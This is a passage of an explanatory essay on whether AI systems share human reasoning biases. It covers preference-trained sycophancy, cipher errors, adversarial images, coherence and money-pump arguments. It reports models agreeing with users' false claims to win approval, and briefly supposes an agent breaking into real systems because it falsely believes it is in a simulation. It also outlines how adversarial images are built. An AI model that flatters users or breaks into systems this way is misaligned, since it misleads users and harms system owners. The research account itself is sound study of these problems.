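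Suppose that a model agrees with a false claim 20 per cent of the time before this training, and that raters choose agreement over correction 55 per cent of the time. The usual method for turning preferences into rewards gives agreeing answers a reward that is higher by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If all answers of each kind receive the same reward, the model will agree 23 per cent of the time when β is 1 and 65 per cent of the time when β is 10. But if the model never agreed with the claim before training, it will still never agree afterwards, whatever the value of β. This fits Huang and Zhang's finding that models yield to users much more often on questions where their own answers vary.

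Shapira and colleagues also tested the idea on real reward models. For each question from a user with a mistaken belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers received the higher average reward on about 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As they increased the number of answers, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing had received the higher average reward and fell on the rest. Since they changed only the number of answers, this is good evidence that the reward caused the change.

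Not all raters favour agreement, however. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded about 42,000 examples from three datasets of human preferences and checked whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In the dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, and the rest were ties. In Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries, the figures were 15.8 and 14.3 per cent. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

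Who does the rating also matters. When users made invalid claims about morality or their dealings with other people, visitors to the website Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable answer by 23 points, while the raters for Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable one.

A model can also learn to agree without human raters. Developers often have another language model judge the answers using written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided correcting the user even on matters of fact. A small Llama model trained with these criteria agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for versions trained with criteria that favoured the opposite values. The effect was small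 even though the researchers had chosen 20 values because they were likely to produce it, and values picked at random had effects in both directions.

Some of the pressure to agree comes from the prompt. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by 7 percentage points on average. A profile of someone else had little effect, so the models were evidently adapting to the particular user. They could have learned this habit from training that rewards approval, but they might also have learned it from human conversation.

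### Errors that follow the probability of the text

Some errors look very unlike human ones. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a model trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if likelihood is irrelevant to the task.

They tested this with simple ciphers that shift every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the shift was 13, which is common on the internet. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, which is much rarer, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when they were likely sentences and 13 per cent when they were unlikely strings of words. When asked to reverse a list of words, it succeeded 97 per cent of the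 time if the result was a likely sentence and 53 per cent if it was not.

A reader can reasonably rely on likelihood when the evidence is unclear. If a smudged word in a letter could be "train" or "brain", someone who has just read about a station will pick "train". If the evidence favours the right answer by 10 to 1, but a wrong answer is 100 times as common in ordinary text, the wrong answer is ten times as probable and choosing it is sensible. With a cipher, only one message fits, so anyone who decodes it properly doesn't need to consider how common the message is. GPT-4 seems to have decoded the letters unreliably and then relied on likelihood, as if it were reading a smudged page. Dependence can explain why a learner would acquire this habit, but construction better explains why it appears in a task like this.

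Training a model to reason reduced the problem but did not remove it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested an early version of OpenAI's o1. The model did much better than earlier ones on rare versions of tasks, but its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely messages to 92 per cent for the most likely. It also tended to use more tokens on unlikely answers. A current model can avoid the problem by writing and running a short program to decode the message.

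Probability also explains some errors that at first look human, such as when a model advises switching doors in the altered Monty Hall problem. McCoy and colleagues conclude from their 2023 experiments that researchers should treat language models as a distinct type of system rather than test them only as if they were people.

### Images that fool machines and sometimes people

If AI systems had human weaknesses only because they were human-like, a system that worked very differently should be harder to fool. Image recognition provides a test. An adversarial image is one altered to make a program misclassify it, often so slightly that a person sees nothing wrong. In a well-known example, one such slight change makes a program label a panda as a gibbon.

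To make such an image, an attacker chooses a wrong label and looks for the altered picture that minimises

−log P(wrong label | altered picture)

while limiting how much any pixel may change. If the attacker has the program's parameters, calculus shows which way to adjust each pixel. Images made to fool one program also often fool others with a different design or different training data, so an attacker may not need access to the target.

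These programs recognise pictures somewhat differently from people, which has made them easier to fool in this way. But the comparison is unfair to the programs, because nobody can read the parameters of a brain and calculate which pixels to change. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, got around this by making images that fooled ten programs at once, hoping they would also fool people. They added a layer to each program that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does.

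Thirty-eight people each saw a picture for about a fifteenth of a second and then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The alterations, which were designed to make programs mislabel the pictures, could have caused human mistakes merely by making the pictures harder to see, so the researchers also showed pictures with only the alteration turned upside down. In another condition neither label was right, so someone might have to choose between "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane altered to make programs call it a dog. The researchers found that the alterations influenced people's choices.

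Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reported in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that such alterations influence people even when they can look for as long as they like, but much less than they influence machines. When an alteration makes a program confidently call an elephant a clock, people asked which of two pictures looks more like a clock choose the altered one only slightly more often than chance.

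Other researchers have asked people to guess what label a machine would give an adversarial image. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) reported that people could often do so. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) found that people's agreement with the machines was weak, and fell to near chance when the choice of images and labels gave fewer superficial clues, such as colour. Even a correct guess doesn't show that people make the same mistake, because a person may see why a program would call a yellow and black pattern a school bus without believing that it is one.

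So a system unlike people is vulnerable to different tricks, but it isn't generally harder to fool. A con artist's experience with people may be of little use against an image classifier, but an attacker with a computer can search for a weakness no person would have thought of. The small effect these alterations have on people also suggests that some of them contain real traces of the wrong object, which any system that learns from pictures might pick up.

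### A model trained to choose as people do

Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues designed Centaur to behave like people, and described it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They further trained Llama 3.1 70B on written records of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. In nearly every experiment, Centaur outperformed psychologists' specialised models at predicting the choices of participants left out of its training data. It also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task.

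After this extra training, Centaur predicted people's choices considerably better than the Llama model it came from. Ordinary pretraining on human text therefore seems to make a model choose only roughly as people do. This fits the low correlations that Ge and colleagues found between people's gambles and those of leading models.

Critics doubt that Centaur makes its choices as people do. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, whereas people usually manage about seven. Psychologists give limited memory as one of the main reasons people use mental shortcuts, and Centaur does not appear to have that limit. Centaur's input also includes a participant's earlier choices, so some of its success in predicting the next one may come from detecting habits, such as repeating the last choice, without modeling why people have them.

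Centaur was also one of the four models whose moral ratings failed to follow people's when *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* reworded the scenarios. It may still be very useful for predicting how people behave in familiar experiments. But its success shows that a system can reproduce many human biases without the limits that are supposed to cause them in people.

### Which explanation fits which weakness

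Among these weaknesses, imitation best explains why models repeat popular misconceptions. The misconceptions were common in the training text, and larger early models repeated them more often. Imitation explains framing effects less fully. Framing shifts the answers of many models that respond without reasoning in the same direction as people's, and in small models the effect depends more on pretraining than on instruction data. But reasoning models that also learned from human text hardly show it. Most likely, models pick up the tendency from human text to a degree that depends on how developers build and train them, and later training can override it.

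Training for human approval is the best explanation for why models give in to insistent users, especially when a user appeals to emotion instead of giving evidence. It may also explain why models write reports containing false claims that they would correct if asked directly. The evidence that rewards can increase sycophancy is stronger than the evidence that raters generally want it. Developers could therefore reduce sycophancy by choosing raters and judging criteria more carefully, without giving up human feedback, which also made GPT-4 more truthful.

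The way the models are built explains the cipher errors and probably much of the effect of repeated statements that have no speaker. Once a prompt contains "The answer is B", B becomes a more likely continuation, whoever wrote it. This cannot be the full explanation, because the models mostly ignored repeated statements when they named an option that did not exist, so the models must have been responding partly to whether the answer was possible.

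Dependence fits cases where a model accepts something it cannot check, such as a stranger's report about a train. As this explanation predicts, models resist a group better when they can check the answer. Dependence may also explain anchoring, if a model treats a number in the question as a hint. But it does not explain why a model would repeat a claim it already has good reason to reject.

The best way to test whether these weaknesses depend on learning from humans would be to study a capable system that had learned to use other people's reports without training on human text or human ratings. None of these experiments had such a system. Image classifiers come closest, because although people labelled their training pictures, they weren't trained to imitate human arguments or please users. Changing a few pixels can still make them misclassify an image.

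## Whether a capable artificial agent would be irrational

A machine could learn every mental shortcut that people use and still be rational, if the shortcuts are good. The argument from human-likeness depends on the premise that they are not. Many psychologists in the 1970s concluded the same from experiments like those of Tversky and Kahneman, and two of them wrote that such discoveries had "bleak implications for human rationality".

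### Whether human shortcuts are irrational

The philosopher Cohen (2008), in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, first published in 1981, found this hard to reconcile with ordinary life, since the students who failed the experimenters' tests came from the same group that goes on to run the institutions of modern civilisation. Cohen relied on a distinction from linguistics between competence, the rules a person has mastered, and performance, what she does on a given occasion. A tired speaker may produce a muddled sentence and still know the language. Cohen thought that experiments could reveal only failures of performance, whereas the pessimists, as *Reason and Rationality* describes them, thought that ordinary people lack the competence itself for many kinds of reasoning and have only error-prone heuristics to fall back on.

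*Rationality and reflective equilibrium* (1994) sets out the reasoning behind this view. We find out which rules of inference are correct by starting from people's intuitions about good and bad reasoning, then adjusting the rules and the intuitions until they fit together, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. We find out what people's competence is by applying the same method to the same intuitions. The two results therefore cannot differ, so people's competence must be rational.

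The weak point in Cohen's argument is that some people's intuitions may settle on a bad rule. A gambler who has thought about roulette for years may still believe that red is due after a run of black, and the argument would make his rule correct for him. Cohen could answer that the gambler should also take probability theory into account. But if the correct rules are the ones people would accept after studying probability theory, they may differ from the rules people follow now. Even if Cohen is right, a con artist can exploit a lapse in performance just as well as a lack of competence.

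Another defence is that shortcuts often give better answers than fuller methods. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) describes two. Suppose someone has to guess which of two cities is larger from clues such as whether a city has a football team in the top league. In *tallying*, she counts the clues in favour of each city, weighting them equally. In *take-the-best*, she goes through the clues in order of how often each has been right and uses only the first one on which the cities differ.

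In 20 studies, researchers compared both shortcuts with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that finds the best weight for every clue. They fitted each method to half of the data and tested it on the other half. Regression fit the first half more closely, but both shortcuts predicted the second half better. Take-the-best used an average of only 2.4 clues, compared with 7.7 for the other two methods. Experienced decision theorists who guessed the result in advance expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

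Regression did worse because it overfitted, meaning that it treated accidents in its sample as real patterns. Gigerenzer and Brighton explain this with a formula from statistics:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias here is the difference between the truth and a method's average guess over all the samples it might have seen. Variance is how much the guesses change from one sample to another. Suppose a simple method of forecasting temperature is 2 degrees too low on average but has a variance of only 1, while a flexible method has no bias and a variance of 9. Leaving out noise, the average squared error is the bias squared plus the variance, which is 5 for the simple method and 9 for the flexible one, so the biased method is better.

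Shortcuts don't always give better predictions. Gigerenzer and Brighton constructed one artificial environment in which take-the-best did worse than a version that also considered how the clues were related. Their defence of shortcuts also doesn't justify every human bias. Ignoring a weak clue can improve a prediction, but accepting a programme described as "saves 200" and rejecting the same programme described as "400 die" doesn't improve any prediction.

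### Stopping when further thought costs too much

Gigerenzer and Brighton's shortcuts would be worth using even if thinking took no time or effort. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths instead start from the limits on thinking. In their resource-rational analysis, a way of thinking is rational if it makes the best use of the thinker's limited time, memory and computation, even if someone with unlimited resources would do better.

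Anchoring is a good example. Take the question about the percentage of United Nations members that are African, and suppose that a person would settle on 35 if she thought for long enough. She starts from the number on the wheel of fortune and adjusts it step by step, and each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 35. Each step also costs her some effort, which she considers as bad as an error of 2 percentage points. After *t* steps, her total cost is

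starting distance × 0.8^t + 2t

Another step is worthwhile only if a fifth of the remaining distance is more than 2, so she should stop once she is within 10 points of 35. The table shows where she stops with this threshold and with higher and lower ones. The figures are illustrative, but the middle row is close to the real experiment's median answers of 25 and 45.

| Cost of each step | Answer after seeing 10 | Answer after seeing 65 |
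|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 15.0 | 54.2 |
| 2 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| 0.02 | 34.9 | 35.1 |

Her answer still leans towards the anchor, but removing the rest of the bias isn't worth the extra steps to her. Ten more steps from 26.8 would bring her within 1 point of 35, at an extra cost of 20. Lieder and Griffiths's own model is more complicated because its adjustments are partly random, but the expected error shrinks in a similar way.

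Critics answer that this can excuse any error. Someone who says 15 has hardly thought, yet her answer is optimal if each step takes between 4 and 5 points off her score. If a psychologist may choose that deduction after seeing the answer, no answer will count as irrational. The theory therefore needs evidence about the deduction that doesn't come from the errors themselves. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues provided some in 2018 by setting the penalties for time and for errors in their experiments. People adjusted further from the anchor when the penalty for errors was higher, and less far when the penalty for time was higher, as the theory predicts.

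That is good evidence that people stop adjusting for a reason, but it doesn't explain why they would start from a number they believe a wheel produced at random. They would usually need to adjust less if they started from their own rough guess.

### Machines with different limits

In 2020 Griffiths argued that much of what is distinctive about human intelligence comes from three limits. People have only a lifetime to learn, one brain to compute with, and only slow ways, such as speech, to pass on what they know. But developers can give a machine more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, add processors, and copy its parameters exactly.

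A machine with different limits should use different shortcuts. If each step of adjustment takes a hundredth of the resources, the best stopping point almost removes the anchoring bias, as the last row of the table shows. More data also changes which method is best, because variance is often roughly inversely proportional to the amount of data. With ten times as much data, the simple way of forecasting temperature, which was better with the small sample, would have an error of about 4.1 and the flexible one about 0.9.

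A capable machine would still have some biases, because no machine is free of limits, but they would not necessarily be the biases people have. Chess has a best sequence of moves, but Gigerenzer and Brighton point out that no computer or mind can find it. Language models also have shortcuts of their own. GPT-4, for example, tends to decode a cipher into whatever sentence is common.

Resource rationality describes which shortcuts would suit a machine, but training may not find them. A model trained on human text may pick up a shortcut that suited the people who wrote it but does not suit the model. Resource rationality is also a poor explanation of the anchoring that researchers have measured in models, because longer reasoning did not reliably reduce it.

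### Money pumps

Some writers on AI expect capable agents to become fully rational. Their main argument is that an incoherent agent wastes its resources or loses them to others, so a sufficiently capable agent would notice its incoherence and fix it.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. She is in Chicago with $100, and a travel agent charges $1 for each move. She pays to go to New York, then to Memphis, then back to Chicago, where she now has $97, though she regarded every move as an improvement. After 33 rounds she has $1 left. As with the taxi, the train and the bus, no utility function can represent these circular preferences.

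Omohundro thinks that competition removes such faults in people and animals, but only those that someone is currently exploiting. An AI system that can examine and rewrite itself could look for every possible weakness in advance, and would have a reason to remove them all if doing so did not take too many resources. In the limit, it would behave as "a rational economic agent".

The proviso about cost matters a great deal. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's argument, notes that real agents can be only approximately rational, and that a theorem about exploitable agents does not directly imply that an AI system will be driven to become rational. If nobody ever offers the traveller that circle of trips, she loses nothing by keeping her preferences, and correcting them might take a lot of effort.

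### What the theorems prove

Omohundro also says that, by a theorem, any agent that does not act as if it maximised expected utility can be exploited. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no such theorem exists. People usually have in mind John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms. These include transitivity, which the traveller violates, and completeness, which requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. This theorem is not about exploitation. Other theorems are, but they either concern only degrees of belief or assume completeness.

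An agent's preferences can be incomplete even though it always has to choose something. In Thornley's example, someone cannot decide between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it, but she might well remain undecided. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps is not maximising expected utility.

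One can try to exploit her as well. Suppose she has the egg and a dollar. She swaps them for the album, since she does not prefer either option, and later swaps the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar for nothing. But she can prevent this with a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, she will not accept the egg alone, so she keeps the album. The policy never requires her to act against a preference, because she never preferred the egg to the album.

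Critics reply that a woman who always keeps the album in this position behaves just as if she had come to prefer it. That may be so, but her preference then depends on what she turned down earlier, so a single set of utilities for the egg and the album will not predict it.

Thornley's policy doesn't help the traveller, because his proof assumes that the agent has no circular preferences. A traveller who foresees the whole circle may refuse to start, though philosophers have designed more elaborate money pumps to exploit her too. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson finds such arguments compelling for transitivity, completeness and a third axiom. Thornley answers that they depend on assumptions that agents with preferential gaps can escape. Gustafsson is also asking what rationality requires, while Omohundro was predicting what machines will be like. So circular preferences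 are a weakness that a capable agent has some reason to fix, but nobody has proved that every capable agent will end up maximising expected utility.

### Coherence in questionnaires

Researchers can measure whether models become more coherent as they improve. In 2023 Yiting Chen and three other economists had a version of GPT-3.5 divide budgets between pairs of goods at varying prices. An inconsistent shopper might buy five pears when five apples cost half as much, and later buy five apples when five pears cost half as much. GPT's choices were more consistent than those of people in a parallel experiment, but the wording of the task affected its consistency considerably.

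Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked a broader question of 23 models. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and repeatedly made the models choose between two of them, in both orders. They then looked for utilities that would predict the choices, using the formula

P(model chooses x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

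Here μ is the average utility of an outcome, σ² is how much it varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5 and 1 becoming about 0.84. The better these utilities predict choices that the researchers held back, the more coherent the model is.

Prediction improved steadily as models grew larger. Circular preferences became rarer, and the largest models showed them in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled sets of three outcomes. Larger models also valued a gamble closer to the probability-weighted average value of its possible outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

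However, one kind of incoherence grew with scale. Larger models' choices between money now and money later fitted a hyperbolic curve better, as people's do, and an exponential curve worse. A hyperbolic discounter might value an amount due in *n* months at the amount divided by (1 + 0.2n). She takes $1,000 today over $1,100 next month, which is worth $917 to her. But if she is due $1,000 in 12 months, she will want to switch to $1,100 in 13 months, because the two are worth $294 and $306 to her. A year later she will want to switch back. Somebody could charge her for both switches, much as the travel agent charges for trips. An exponential discounter would not want to switch back, because her preference between the two payments would stay the same as they got closer.

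### Criticisms of the measurements

Mazeika and colleagues required an answer of "A" or "B", which hides any preferential gaps. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also let 24 models answer that two options were equal or that it depended. The share of stated preferences that were neutral then ranged from 48.2 to 100 per cent across models. Some of these answers may reflect training that discourages models from taking sides. Even so, a model's consistent choice of "A" or "B" when it has no other option is weak evidence that its preferences are complete.

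Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, question the idea that a model assigns one utility to each outcome. They had seven open models choose repeatedly between jokes, between people whom a runaway car might kill, between cities by population, and between isotopes by half-life. If a model has a single ordering plus random noise, its choices should satisfy a strict condition. For instance, if it chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent, it should choose A over C at least 80 per cent. The models violated the condition far more often than chance would explain, even when the researchers kept the prompt and the order of the options fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete.

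Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model draws on several orderings, each of them consistent. Suppose it uses one of these at random for each answer:

- A over B over C
- B over C over A
- C over A over B

It will then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Social theorists have long known that a vote among consistent people can produce this kind of cycle. The explanation is plausible for a system trained on the writing of millions of people, and a mixture of orderings often predicted the choices better than a single ordering did. But in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the best mixture contained only one ordering, so something else must explain the inconsistencies in those cases.

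These results are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues. A model that chooses A over C 75 per cent of the time in the example above violates the strict condition without having circular preferences. The models Chawla and colleagues tested were also fairly small, with at most 35 billion parameters.

The type of inconsistency matters too. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found almost no circular preferences in models' choices between investment portfolios, with transitivity scores from 0.957 to 1. But when two portfolios were nearly identical, some models chose by position. The models also violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding a third option should not change how someone weighs the first two. A shop could exploit this by adding an item it doesn't expect anyone to buy.

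### Whether coherent answers guide behaviour

A model might answer a questionnaire consistently without acting on its answers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first measured the preferences of seven models by much the same method. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-back choices. They then had each model enter essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations in a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund either an outcome the model had ranked high or one it had ranked low. Other models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

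The entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The models were able to write better, because telling them that a good performance was important produced the better entry 76.8 per cent of the time. They also took some account of consequences, since entries whose sponsor would fund something plainly harmful won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries with no sponsor. The chance-level result shows that a model's coherent stated choices are poor evidence that it will work towards what it chose. The measured preferences may still be real, because a conscientious translator also does her best whoever benefits.

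Models can also be incoherent in their mistakes. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula that Gigerenzer and Brighton used, error = bias² + variance, to repeated answers from the same model. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has only bias, and the more its wrong answers differ, the larger the share of variance. That share was higher on questions where models reasoned for longer. It was also higher in longer attempts than in shorter attempts at the same question, although accuracy was similar. Larger models in the Qwen3 family made more consistent errors on easy questions and tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

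The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. Long reasoning may also be a symptom of confusion rather than its cause, since incoherence fell slightly when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget. Still, the result is evidence against the view that greater capability always makes models more coherent. Bigger models made fewer errors overall, but their remaining errors on hard problems were not clearly more orderly.

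*In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (Qian and He, 2026) defines irrationality so broadly that every model has plenty of it. Its measure, rational value risk, is the gap between the utility of a model's answers and the utility of perfectly rational ones. On mathematics and programming problems, a perfectly rational answer is a correct one, so the measure equals the error rate. GPT-5.5 scored 0.431 on a set of competition problems, so it got 43.1 per cent wrong. This definition confuses irrationality with lack of ability, since it would count a schoolchild as irrational for being unable to solve an Olympiad problem.

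Their results on reasoning length are more useful. Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, got 85.8 per cent of school arithmetic problems wrong with no written reasoning, 15.2 per cent with up to 256 tokens of reasoning, and 12.3 per cent with up to 2,048. Most of the improvement came within the first 256 tokens, so a resource-rational model would often stop early and accept the remaining mistakes.

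*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) reviews research on models that shop on people's behalf. It cites findings that models choose between gambles more consistently than people do but are more easily swayed by nudges, which are changes in how a shop presents its options. Models also tend to make more similar choices than people do, so a seller who finds a presentation that works on one model could use it on many customers at once. Reusens and colleagues ran no experiment of their own and leave open how markets where models shop would behave.

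### Whether coherence protects against deception

Greater coherence would fully protect an agent from some kinds of manipulation. An agent without circular preferences will not pay for a series of trades that leaves it where it started. If it treats equivalent descriptions alike, a manipulator cannot sway it toward a gamble by describing the alternatives as losses. And if its credences obey the laws of probability, nobody can sell it a set of bets that is certain to lose money. These tricks work even on someone who knows every relevant fact, because they depend only on a conflict among her own beliefs or preferences.

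A liar usually relies on his victim's ignorance rather than on any incoherence, so even a perfectly coherent agent will form false beliefs when the evidence misleads it. Thornley makes a similar point about exploitation. If an agent loses money because it did not know which trades were coming, the problem may be its lack of knowledge rather than its preferences.

Coherence can even prevent an agent from correcting a mistake. By Bayes' rule, an agent that gives a hypothesis a credence of exactly 0 will keep it at 0 whatever evidence arrives. An agent that was certain from the start that it was in a simulation could therefore break into real systems for hours without violating the laws of probability. Coherence also makes an agent apply a false belief more widely. The model that Slocum and colleagues trained on a false law of gravity used that law to solve problems, but called it false when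 asked to criticise a passage containing it. That contradiction gave users a chance to notice the error. A fully coherent model that had accepted the false law would have treated it as true in both tasks.

Maximising expected utility also exposes an agent to a kind of exploitation that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for $10 and promises to return tomorrow with a reward worth a thousand trillion dollars. The agent gives this a credence of only one in a trillion, but if it values money in proportion to the amount, the promise has an expected value of $1,000, so it pays. If it had refused, the stranger could have promised more. Most people would dismiss him without calculating. A coherent agent can resist him if there is a limit to how much it values any reward, or if its credence in a promise falls at least as fast as the promise grows. Coherence requires neither condition,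 so one of them would have to come from the agent's design or training.
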